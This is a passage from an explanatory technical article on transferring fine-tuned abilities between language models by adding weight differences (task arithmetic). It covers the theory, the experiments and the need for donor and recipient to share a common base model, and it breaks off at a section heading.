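# Transferring fine-tuned abilities between language models by adding parameter differences

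## Base models, fine-tuned models and the difference between them

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, using a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers, usually in two rounds. The first is a long round on general text, which produces a base model. The second, called fine-tuning, is shorter and changes the parameters to turn the base model into a chat assistant or make it better at a task such as mathematics. Since both models' parameters are lists of the same length, anyone who has both can subtract the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and add the difference to a third model, in the hope of transferring the ability.

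*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) gave the technique its usual form and called the difference a task vector. Other papers call it a chat vector, diff vector or delta. "Weight difference" is the plainest name and covers all of these.

People want the method because it needs no training data and only a few arithmetic operations per parameter, and the resulting model is exactly as large and fast as the original. In *K2-Horizon*, a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the K2 Team (2026) writes that reinforcement learning for its largest model took 4.7 days and produced five specialists, while combining them into one model took a few minutes. The team's rule is more elaborate than plain addition, but it also works from each specialist's change relative to the shared starting model. There are also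 many fine-tuned models to draw on. By 2022, Ilharco and colleagues counted over 3,000 on Hugging Face, a public repository, that people had fine-tuned from a single version of the small language model BERT.

### What the parameters are

Text enters a language model in pieces called tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that the model can read and write. Each token has its own row of numbers, called the token embedding, in a table. In the 7B model of *K2-Horizon*, the vocabulary has 250,624 tokens and each row has 4,096 numbers, so the table holds just over a billion parameters.

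The rows for the tokens of a text then pass through this model's 36 layers in sequence. Each layer consists mostly of matrices, which are rectangular grids of parameters that the program multiplies the layer's input by. Some of the matrices belong to the attention mechanism, which lets each position in the text use information from other positions. The rest transform each position on its own. After the last layer, one more matrix, as large as the embedding table, produces a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model has 9.0 billion parameters, 6.9 billion of them in the layers.

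A model's activations are the numbers that pass through its layers while it processes a text. They differ for every text, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how large each matrix is and in what order the operations run. Two models can have the same architecture but entirely different parameter values.

### What each kind of training does to them

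Pretraining starts from an initial set of values, usually random. The program predicts the next token of a real text, measures how far off the prediction was (the loss), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. The K2 Team trained the 7B model this way on about 22 trillion tokens. Continued pretraining repeats this process on new text, starting from a base model, and developers often use it to add a language. It makes the model fluent but teaches it little about how to respond to users. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, continued pretraining made the base model fluent in the target languages, but the model needed a separate stage to learn to follow requests, keep up a conversation and answer in the language the user asked for.

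In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of a request followed by a good answer and train the model to predict the answer. Other models now often generate the examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, for instance, generated most of those for *K2-Horizon*. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task several times without example answers, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

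Reinforcement learning leaves more of a model's parameters unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage. They found that between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning, but only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count using a more careful test of equality and found the same contrast, with 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

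Rounding explains part of this. Models commonly store their parameters in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size is lost in storage, so a weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes. Reinforcement learning tends to take smaller steps than that. When Zhu and colleagues raised the step size, most of the apparent lack of change disappeared, though they argue that rounding cannot be the full explanation, because the training software adds up the small steps in a more precise format. In their view, the pretrained model itself steers the visible changes toward certain regions of its matrices. Either way, many of the exact zeros in a reinforcement-learning difference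 are places where the change was too small to record. The recorded changes are scattered through nearly all the matrices, so one cannot isolate the new skill by extracting a few layers.

Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. The developer freezes a matrix of the base model and trains two thin matrices beside it, whose product has the same shape as the frozen one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 64 trains one matrix of 4,096 by 64 and another of 64 by 4,096, about 524,000 numbers in all. Their product can change all 16.8 million entries, but only along at most 64 independent directions. This product is already the weight difference, so no subtraction is needed. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit on rank, and the differences that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had more than 99%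 of the highest possible rank. Reinforcement learning may not need changes of such high rank, however, since Zhu and colleagues cite a report in which adapters of rank 1 matched full reinforcement learning.

### Subtracting and adding

Write θ for the full list of a model's parameters. The weight difference τ is

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

with the subtraction done entry by entry. The transfer is

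θ_new = θ_recipient + λτ

The donor is the fine-tuned model that supplies τ, and the recipient is the model that gets it. The scaling coefficient λ controls how much of τ is added. If the recipient is the donor's own base model and λ is 1, the sum is the donor. With any other recipient, the sum is a model that nobody has trained. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing several values on held-out examples, so the method still needed some data, though not for training. They also used negative values of λ to remove a behaviour from a model.

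Suppose one developer has turned a base model into an English chat model, and another has continued pretraining the same base model in another language. The second developer wants their model to have the chat ability too.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chat model (donor) | 1.2 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight difference τ | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
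| Language-adapted model (recipient) | 1.0 | 2.6 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| Sum with λ = 1 | 1.2 | 2.6 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum with λ = 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 | −1.15 | 0.4 |

Parameters 2 and 4 keep their values from language training because chat training didn't change them. Parameter 1 gets the chat model's value. Both trainings changed parameter 3. Chat training lowered it by 0.5 and language training raised it by 0.1, so adding both changes gives −1.4, a value that neither model had. Setting λ to 0.5 halves the change from chat training and leaves the change from language training as it was. Real models have billions of parameters, and when both trainings are dense, both change most of them, as with parameter 3.

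The parameter difference depends on which earlier version is used as the base. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies six open base models, including OLMo 3 7B, which its developers trained into three separate lines, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation and one that went straight to reinforcement learning. They also released checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved after individual stages. Subtracting the base from the final conversation model gives the combined effect of all its fine-tuning, while subtracting the checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning gives only the effect of the later stages. The differences from each stage add up exactly to the total, so a user can transfer one stage without the others.

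Adding a parameter difference entry by entry requires the donor and recipient to have the same architecture, with every matrix matching in shape. The 3.7B and 7B models of *K2-Horizon* both have 36 layers, but their rows are 2,560 and 4,096 numbers long, so a difference taken from one cannot be added to the other. A change of vocabulary causes a smaller mismatch. A developer who adds tokens for a new language lengthens the embedding table, and the donor has no rows to match the new ones. The usual solution is to add the difference only where the two models overlap. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) describe methods that first convert a difference into the shape the other model requires, a separate operation that plain addition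 does not include.

### Methods that resemble it

Merging means combining the parameters of several models into one without further training. Two ways to do this are adding a weight difference and averaging weights. *Model soups* (2022) averaged several fine-tuned versions of a model and often produced a model better than the best of them. In the example above, averaging the chat model and the language-adapted model gives (1.1, 2.3, −1.2, 0.45), which is the base model plus half of each change. The recipient therefore keeps only half of the change from its language training and gains half of the change from chat training, whereas adding τ preserves the full language change.

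Distillation transfers an ability by training a student model on answers written by a teacher model. For instance, DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on long worked solutions from its much larger R1. An advantage is that teacher and student can have quite different architectures, but someone has to generate the data and pay for the training.

The name "task vector" causes worse confusion, because some papers use it for a set of activations rather than a difference in parameters. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) use it this way in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, and acknowledge in a footnote that they took the term from Ilharco's group. They gave a model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", copied the activations at the last arrow from a middle layer, and pasted them in at the same place while the model processed a new word with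 no examples before it. The model's accuracy was then 80% to 90% of what it had been with the examples in view. With neither examples nor vector, its accuracy was only 10% to 20%. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also use the term for activations in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, while Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) study much the same thing under another name in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Work on steering, such as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), also adds a vector to the activations, to change the sentiment of a text or make it less toxic.

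None of this changes the parameters. For the 7B model above, an activation vector at one position has 4,096 numbers, while a weight difference has nine billion. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. However, *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) converts steering vectors into weight changes.

The most closely related method subtracts output scores instead of parameters. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses two 7B models from Meta's Llama 2 family, a base model and its chat version, to guide the 70B base model. At every token, the method subtracts the small base model's scores from the chat version's scores and adds the result to the large model's scores. This closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and Meta's chat version. The 7B models' weight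 difference could not have been added to the 70B model because their matrices have different sizes, but adding scores requires only a shared vocabulary. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to reasoning. The small distilled Qwen model guided a 32B model and raised its average across six benchmarks by 21.5% in relative terms. With a table mapping one vocabulary onto another, the small model could also guide models from other families.

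Combining outputs requires running three models for every token the system generates, but it makes the output more predictable. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, prove that a combination of outputs performs each component's task correctly if the components act on separate stretches of the text. They note that methods that work on parameters offer only limited guarantees about the output.

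### What a transfer takes for granted

The formula can be applied to any two lists of the right length, but the ability transfers only if three further conditions hold, at least roughly.

Corresponding parameters must play the same role in both models. The K2 Team copied the depth, row length and attention layout of its 7B model from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so the two models' attention matrices have the same shapes and one can add a Qwen difference to them. But the K2 Team trained its model from scratch, so there is no reason to expect the entry in row 12, column 300 to play the same role in both. Ilharco and colleagues defined the addition for any model of the same architecture, but noted that all their experiments used models with a common origin. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) is stricter and treats such arithmetic as defined only when every difference comes from the same pretrained parameters.

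The method relies on the effects of separate changes adding up. These effects add only approximately, even though the parameter differences themselves add exactly, because a network multiplies values together and passes them through nonlinear functions. Suppose that some output in the four-parameter example were the product of parameters 1 and 2. The base model gives 2.0. Chat training raises this by 0.4 and language training by 0.6, so the two together should give 3.0. The combined model gives 1.2 × 2.6 = 3.12. The extra 0.12 is a small example of interference, a departure from what the separate differences would predict, which can arise in many places in a deep network.

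Finally, the difference must contain the wanted ability and little else. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) describes a weight difference as the change that the training induced, which with full fine-tuning means every change across the network. If the chat model's training examples were all in English, the difference may also include a habit of answering in English, the tone of the examples, and the effects of anything the model forgot during training. Subtracting the weights does not separate these from the wanted ability, and λ scales them all equally.

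## Why adding a weight difference can work

Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a weight difference to remove a behaviour, added several differences to combine tasks, and built a difference for a new task from those for related tasks. Most of their experiments used CLIP, a family of OpenAI image classifiers that match pictures to written labels. They ran fewer experiments on language models, using two older, fairly small ones, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's T5.

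### Subtraction, addition and analogy

In a test of subtraction on images, CLIP was fine-tuned separately on eight tasks, such as recognising car models, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. The weight difference for each task was then subtracted from the base model. In the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the task being removed fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as a control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

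The language version of the experiment aimed to reduce toxic text. GPT-2 Large was fine-tuned on toxic online comments, and the resulting weight difference was subtracted from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the more obvious remedy, reduced it only to 1.8%. After the subtraction, perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9.

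The best evidence for addition also comes from images. Ilharco and colleagues added the differences from two fine-tuned CLIP models to the base model, and the combined model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy that each fine-tuned model had on its own task. Adding all eight differences kept 91.2%. For text, they took a T5-base model fine-tuned on one task from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and added a difference from another T5 model published on Hugging Face, choosing the one that did best on held-out data. This raised the average over four tasks from 78.1 to 78.6.

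The analogies have the form "A is to B as C is to D". Suppose a developer has Amazon reviews labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled Yelp reviews. The developer can estimate the missing difference as

τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

where the two "text" differences come from training on the reviews without their labels. For T5-small this gave 89.9% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 88.6% for a model trained only on the Amazon labels and 91.1% for one trained on Yelp labels. For T5-large the gain over Amazon labels alone was 0.1 points. An image version used photographs and sketches, so that the difference for sketched lions, say, comes from sketched dogs plus photographed lions minus photographed dogs. It raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.4 points on average, about as much as a hundred labelled examples of the target group would have. The sentiment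 analogy is close in form to the transfer of chat ability to a new language, with English in the place of Amazon and the new language in the place of Yelp.

Ilharco and colleagues also noticed that most pairs of CLIP differences were nearly orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and summing gives a number close to zero relative to their lengths. The exceptions came from related tasks, such as reading digits. They suggested that orthogonality lets differences combine with little interference. This is a reasonable guess, but orthogonality can't be enough, as a very small example shows.

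### When effects add

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ on an input x. The gradient, ∇f(x; θ), lists how fast that output changes as each parameter changes. For a small enough weight difference τ,

f(x; θ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)·τ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing. With two differences the same approximation gives

f(x; θ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)·τ₁ + ∇f(x; θ)·τ₂

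so each difference contributes exactly what it would contribute alone. In a transfer, τ₁ can be the language training that separates the recipient from the base model and τ₂ the donor's chat training. Where the approximation holds, chat training has the same effect on the language-adapted model as it had on the base.

This additivity fails when parameters are multiplied together, as in the earlier four-parameter example. In the simplest case, f = w₁·w₂ starts at (1, 1). Raising either parameter to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2, so additivity predicts 3 when both are raised, but the output is 4. The first-order formula is exact for each change alone, so testing the two differences separately would not reveal the error. The two changes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), interact even though they are orthogonal.

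The extra 1 is the product of the two changes, so it shrinks quickly if both shrink. With changes of 0.5 each, additivity predicts 2 and the output is 2.25. In a transfer, though, λ scales only the donor's change. If w₁ stays at 2 and w₂ rises to 1.5, the output is 3 instead of the predicted 2.5, and the unwanted 0.5 is as large as the effect the donor's change would have had alone. Lowering λ reduces the wanted and unwanted effects by the same factor. Transfer is therefore harder when the recipient has moved far from the base, even with a small λ.

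According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), adding weight differences assumes that the differences are approximately orthogonal and that the fine-tuned models stay in the same low-loss region as their base.

One can also compare addition with training on all the tasks at once, as Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) do in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. Suppose training on task t takes a single step from the base model, with step size η, and uses the whole dataset to compute it. The weight difference is then −η∇Lₜ(θ_base), where Lₜ is the loss on that task. Adding the differences for all tasks, scaled by λ, gives

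θ_base − λη Σ ∇Lₜ(θ_base)

which is exactly one step of joint training with step size λη. From the second step on, each separate training run computes its gradient at its own new parameters, and the sum drifts away from joint training. The gap grows with η² and with the curvature of the losses, meaning how quickly their gradients change from place to place.

On seven image benchmarks, gradients from the first five passes through the data had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those from the first pass (1 means the same direction). Combining models after a single pass worked about as well as combining fully trained ones. These results suggest that addition can approximate joint training with little compute, at least for short fine-tuning of image models. The exact proof doesn't cover Adam, an optimiser commonly used for language models, though Zhou and colleagues expect the intuition to carry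 over.

### Weight disentanglement

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) found evidence against a popular explanation, that fine-tuning changes the parameters so little that the first-order formula holds. The paper tested three sizes of CLIP on the same eight tasks, replacing the real network with the first-order formula and using the parameter differences from ordinary fine-tuning. If the explanation were right, accuracy would hardly have changed. Instead, it fell well below the real network's, both on single tasks and when all eight differences were added.

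They then trained the formula itself. In this linearised training, the model is the first-order approximation around the base from start to finish, so the link between its parameters and its outputs is exactly linear. Average accuracies after adding all eight differences were:

| CLIP model | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary differences put into the formula | Linearised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
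| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 48.4% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 65.0% | 81.3% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% | 88.5% |

Adding weight differences from linearised training scored up to 5.8 points higher than adding those from ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting them lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by up to 13.1 points more, with about the same accuracy on the control. The advantage when adding was smallest for the largest model. So addition works even though ordinary fine-tuning isn't linear, and it works better when training is linear.

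To account for this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, weight disentanglement. Take T tasks whose inputs don't overlap, with differences τ₁ to τ_T and coefficients λ₁ to λ_T. The model is disentangled if its output splits into separate parts,

f(x; θ_base + Σ λₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σ gₜ(x; λₜτₜ)

where gₜ is zero for every input outside task t, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the tasks. In practice, a combined model that receives a picture of a traffic sign must answer as if it contained only the traffic-sign difference. When it receives a picture from none of the tasks, it must answer like the base model.

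The parts don't have to be linear. For example, a network could output w₁² for cars and w₂² for satellite photographs, again starting at (1, 1). Raising w₁ to 2 changes the output for cars from 1 to 4, where the first-order formula predicts 3. The output for satellite photographs stays at 1 because it depends only on w₂, so changes to the two weights don't interfere with each other. A disentangled model can still do badly on every task.

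Real models meet the condition only approximately. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how often adding a second difference changed the model's prediction on the first one's inputs. For CLIP, predictions rarely changed when the weights were close to the base model, but changed more often once the coefficients went above 1. This fits the common finding that the best λ is below 1.

The property seems to come from pretraining. The smallest CLIP architecture, when fine-tuned from random parameters, averaged 48.5% on single tasks, but adding the eight differences gave only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that returns to these experiments, still lists how pretraining produces the property as an open question.

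### Keeping each difference to its own inputs

Linearity on its own doesn't produce disentanglement. If a network outputs w₁ + w₂ for every input, the effects of two changes add perfectly, yet each change also alters the answers on the other task's inputs. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) make this objection in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*. For a linearised model they add the missing requirement,

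∇f(x; θ_base)·τₜ = 0 for every input x that belongs to another task

so that the difference for one task has no first-order effect anywhere else.

Enforcing this directly would require the other tasks' data during training, which a developer working alone doesn't have. Their method, TaLoS, instead looks for parameters that matter little to any task. It estimates how strongly the base model's output probabilities respond to each parameter, freezes the responsive ones, and trains only the least sensitive 1% to 10%. This works only if the insensitive parameters are roughly the same for every task. Iurada and colleagues checked this by using one task's data to find the least sensitive 10% and deleting those parameters. Accuracy on the other tasks mostly stayed close to its original level, and barely changed in T5-Large.

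TaLoS did best at addition for all three sizes of CLIP. They also tested three sizes of T5 on seven language tasks, including science questions, paraphrase detection and working out what a pronoun refers to. Average accuracies after addition were:

| | T5-Small | T5-Base | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.7% | 53.5% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.0% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Linearised training | 64.1% | 74.7% | 69.4% |
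| TaLoS | 65.0% | 75.9% | 79.1% |

Linearised training, which gave a large gain in CLIP, helped only slightly in T5-Base and did six points worse than ordinary fine-tuning in T5-Large. On the smallest CLIP model, it also increased the time per training step from 0.37 to 0.70 seconds and memory use from 6.5 to 10.2 GiB. Subtraction was weaker in language models than in CLIP with every method. TaLoS lowered the largest CLIP model's score on the unwanted task from 65.5% to 10.7%, but lowered T5-Large's only from 51.7% to 37.2%.

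Iurada and colleagues observed that even ordinary fine-tuning of T5 on one language task barely changed its accuracy on most of the others, which may explain why special training had less to improve.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that disentanglement describes a successful combination without explaining its cause. It proves that dividing a network's features among tasks in a certain way guarantees both disentanglement and orthogonal weight vectors. On this account, orthogonality is a consequence of the useful property, which fits the two-parameter example, where the vectors were orthogonal but this didn't help. Because that division of features is impractical to enforce, the paper's training method, OrthoReg, encourages orthogonality instead, and it improved several existing methods.

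All these remedies apply while the donor is being trained. Someone who downloads a finished chat model and its base has to work with the difference that ordinary fine-tuning produced.

### What theorems establish about a small transformer

The results so far establish when differences combine, but not whether the combined model will be accurate on new examples. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees about this accuracy without linearising the network.

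The analysis uses a very simple transformer with one layer and one attention head. Every task is a yes-or-no classification that depends on a single pattern, a direction μ in the space of token embeddings. Each token in an input is μ, its opposite −μ, or one of many irrelevant vectors, and the answer depends on whether μ or −μ occurs more often. Fine-tuning makes the attention mechanism concentrate on the relevant tokens and aligns many rows of the weight matrix after it with μ or −μ. The weight difference for one task therefore has very little effect on data from a task with an unrelated pattern.

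The relation between two tasks is then a single number, α = μ₁·μ₂. It is positive if the tasks are aligned, so that learning one helps with the other, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. Li and colleagues study the combination

θ_base + τ₁ + λτ₂

For aligned or unrelated tasks, the combined model has low error on both if λ is at least 1 − α + β, where β is a small number that depends on the fine-tuning. Unrelated tasks therefore need a λ of about 1, while tasks with α = 0.5 need only about 0.5 because τ₁ already provides part of the change the second task needs. The upper bound on the first task's error grows with λβ, so λ can't be arbitrarily large. For conflicting tasks, no λ gives low error on both.

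Removing the second task while keeping the first works under nearly opposite conditions. If the tasks are unrelated, any negative λ works as long as it isn't too large in magnitude. If they conflict, a range of negative values works. Removal fails when the tasks are closely aligned, because removing the second also damages the first.

The last theorem concerns a task that none of the donors was trained on. Suppose the known patterns μᵢ are orthogonal to each other, and the new task's pattern has an overlap γᵢ with each, plus a part that is orthogonal to them all. The combination Σλᵢτᵢ gives low error on the new task if at least one overlap isn't zero and

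Σλᵢγᵢ ≥ 1 + c and Σλᵢγᵢ² ≥ 1 + c

for some c between 0 and 1, with no |λᵢ|β above c. If the new task overlaps with only one known task, and γ is 0.5, then λ has to be above 4. This is a long way from the coefficients below 1 that work for CLIP. Li and colleagues relaxed the threshold from 1 + c to 0.2 + c for their own experiments, because a real classifier may need a smaller margin than the theory requires.

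One test of the predictions used an image classifier trained to tell odd digits from even ones. The digits were colored red or green to make pairs of tasks aligned, unrelated or conflicting. The best combination scored 95.6% and 92.5% on aligned tasks, 91.8% and 88.4% on unrelated tasks, and 79.5% and 62.5% on conflicting tasks. On an unseen task, the best combination had a negative coefficient for one of the two donors and reached 91.7%, close to the 92.2% from training on that task directly.

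Their language experiment used Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They first trained it on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together, then subtracted the difference obtained by training the original Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter book alone. The model's overlap with the text of that book fell by 37%, with the second Harry Potter book by 35%, and with *Pride and Prejudice* by 15%. As in the transfer of chat ability, the donor and recipient were different models trained from the same base. The order of the losses agrees with the theory, since the first Harry Potter book was more closely aligned with the second than with *Pride and Prejudice*. But the method was not very selective, because it reduced overlap with the second Harry Potter book nearly as much as with the first.

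### How far real language models meet these conditions

The theorems start from a model whose trainable matrices are random, so it isn't pretrained in any ordinary sense. Addition failed completely for CLIP from a random start. The two results are probably compatible, since each task in the theory has its own clean pattern in the input, whereas a real network has to learn usable features during pretraining. The theorems therefore assume much of what one would want explained. Writing a helpful answer in several paragraphs also doesn't depend on a single pattern, so there is no obvious α or γ to look up before a transfer. Li and colleagues estimate α by comparing the outputs of two fine-tuned models, which is practical for classifiers but harder to interpret for chat.

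Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which some language-model fine-tuning followed the linear approximation and some didn't. They prove that penalising distance from the base model limits how far the fine-tuned model can depart from its linearised version, though too strong a penalty can prevent it from learning the task well.

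*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) examines how the neural tangent kernel changes when language models are fine-tuned. For each pair of inputs, this kernel records the dot product of their gradients, which indicates how much training on one input changes the output on the other. If the model's output were exactly linear in its weights, the kernel would stay constant. In the paper's experiments the kernel changed, but its overall direction remained very stable, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthened features the base model already had. This result is encouraging for short fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence about continued pretraining in a new language, which can change a model much more.

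A more basic mismatch is that weight disentanglement assumes tasks have separate inputs, whereas a request in Tamil belongs to both the language training and the chat ability. If chat training had used only English, and its difference affected only English requests, the combined model would be perfectly disentangled, but the chat ability wouldn't transfer to Tamil at all. For it to transfer, the chat difference must have much the same effect on Tamil requests as on English ones, after language training has changed how the model processes Tamil. Under the first-order formula, this is possible, because ∇f(x; θ)·τ can be large for a Tamil request too, but not guaranteed.

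The T5 experiments include a small example of the same tension. Ordinary fine-tuning on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, raised T5-Small's accuracy on QASC, a set of science questions, to 2.39 times its original level, perhaps because the model got better at multiple-choice questions in general. With TaLoS, which is designed to prevent such side effects, accuracy rose to 1.70 times its original level. TaLoS would usually be the better choice for combining unrelated skills, though ordinary fine-tuning might be better if the skill is meant to carry over to new tasks.

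Most tests have also used conditions that favour the method. *DisTaC* (2025) argues that nearly all studies of combining models for several tasks use highly idealised settings and leave real failures largely unexplored. Plain addition is still used with current language models. *No Task Vector Is an Island* (2026) applies it to SmolLM3 and Qwen models, alongside more elaborate rules, but each combination uses only differences from one model family with the same starting parameters.

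## Why donor and recipient need a common origin

In nearly every success described so far, the donor and the recipient came from the same base model. The argument for requiring this is that a weight difference lists changes to numbered parameters without recording what those parameters do, and that a parameter's role depends on the training run that produced the model. For example, the list may raise parameter 4,017 by 0.02, but a run that started from other random values could have given that parameter's role to a different one. If this is right, the same changes will have a different effect in a model with a different history.

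### One change in two equivalent networks

A network with two hidden units, each of which computes one intermediate number, is enough to show this. Let

f(x) = v₁·relu(w₁x) + v₂·relu(w₂x)

where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Model A has w = (1, −1) and v = (2, 5). Its first unit responds only to positive inputs and its second only to negative ones, so f(1) = 2 and f(−1) = 5. Model B has the same units in the opposite order, with w = (−1, 1) and v = (5, 2). It gives the same output as A for every x.

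Now suppose that fine-tuning A raises v₁ by 1, and someone adds this difference to B.

| | f(1) | f(−1) |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, unchanged | 2 | 5 |
| A with v₁ + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B with v₁ + 1 | 2 | 6 |

The change raises A's output for positive inputs, but in B it raises the output for negative inputs and has no effect on positive ones. Adjusting λ can't help, because it only scales the change to the wrong unit. The correct change to B is to add 1 to v₂, and finding it requires knowing that B's second unit corresponds to A's first.

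Larger networks have the same symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) explains that a network's function stays the same if the rows of one layer's matrix are reordered and the columns of the next layer's matrix are reordered to match. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, and the counts for separate layers multiply, so a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent versions. Only the random seed determines which of them a training run reaches.

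The symmetry applies only to hidden units. Inputs and outputs have fixed meanings, so if two language models share a vocabulary, row 500 of the embedding table represents the same token in both. The 4,096 numbers in that row have no fixed meaning.

Fine-tuning starts from units that already have roles. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, it mostly preserves those roles, so matching parameters in two fine-tuned versions of one base model still do related things. The two-unit example proves only that a difference can have the wrong effect in a model with another history. How much the roles drift in real networks is an empirical question, which researchers have mostly studied by examining models whose parameters lie between those of two trained models.

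### Linear connectivity

Two networks are linearly connected if every network on the straight line between their parameters also performs well. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured this with an error barrier,

barrier = max over t of E((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − ½(E(θ₁) + E(θ₂))

where E is the error rate and t runs from 0 to 1. They counted two networks as connected if the barrier was below two percentage points. Models A and B above fail this test badly. Halfway between them both values of w are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input, even though A and B compute the same function.

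Their experiment tested how much history two networks must share. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both copies to the end with different random orderings and distortions of the images. Then they measured the error at 30 points on the line between the results. When they made the copies before any training, so that both started from identical random values, only the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, stayed connected. For the others, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. Copies made a little later did stay connected:

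| Network | Images | Share of training before the split |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to diverge, which could have explained the result. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the split, no matter when it happened, and the barriers barely changed.

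So the common origin must be a network that has already had some training. Sharing only the random initial weights is enough just for the smallest network. Fine-tuning a language model begins after pretraining, which should be far past the critical point, though these experiments used only image classifiers. Two checkpoints from the same pretraining run are an intermediate case, because they share training only up to the earlier checkpoint.

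*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* calls a shared pretrained start the most important factor in strong linear connectivity between language models. It also gives a bound: the loss of the average of two models exceeds the mean of their losses by at most

(K/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where K limits how quickly the gradient can change. Models fine-tuned from the same base are usually close together, which keeps this limit small. A large distance only makes the guarantee useless, so the bound can't show that unrelated models will fail. A common base is no guarantee of success either. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which some models were not linearly connected even though they shared a pretrained start.

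A transfer also needs something slightly different from linear connectivity. The midpoint of the line between donor and recipient is their average, which has half of each model's change from the base. A transfer with λ = 1 adds both changes in full, so the result is off that line and twice as far from the base as the midpoint. A low barrier along the line is therefore good evidence that matching parameters play the same role in both models, but weaker evidence that the full sum will work.

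### Realigning the units

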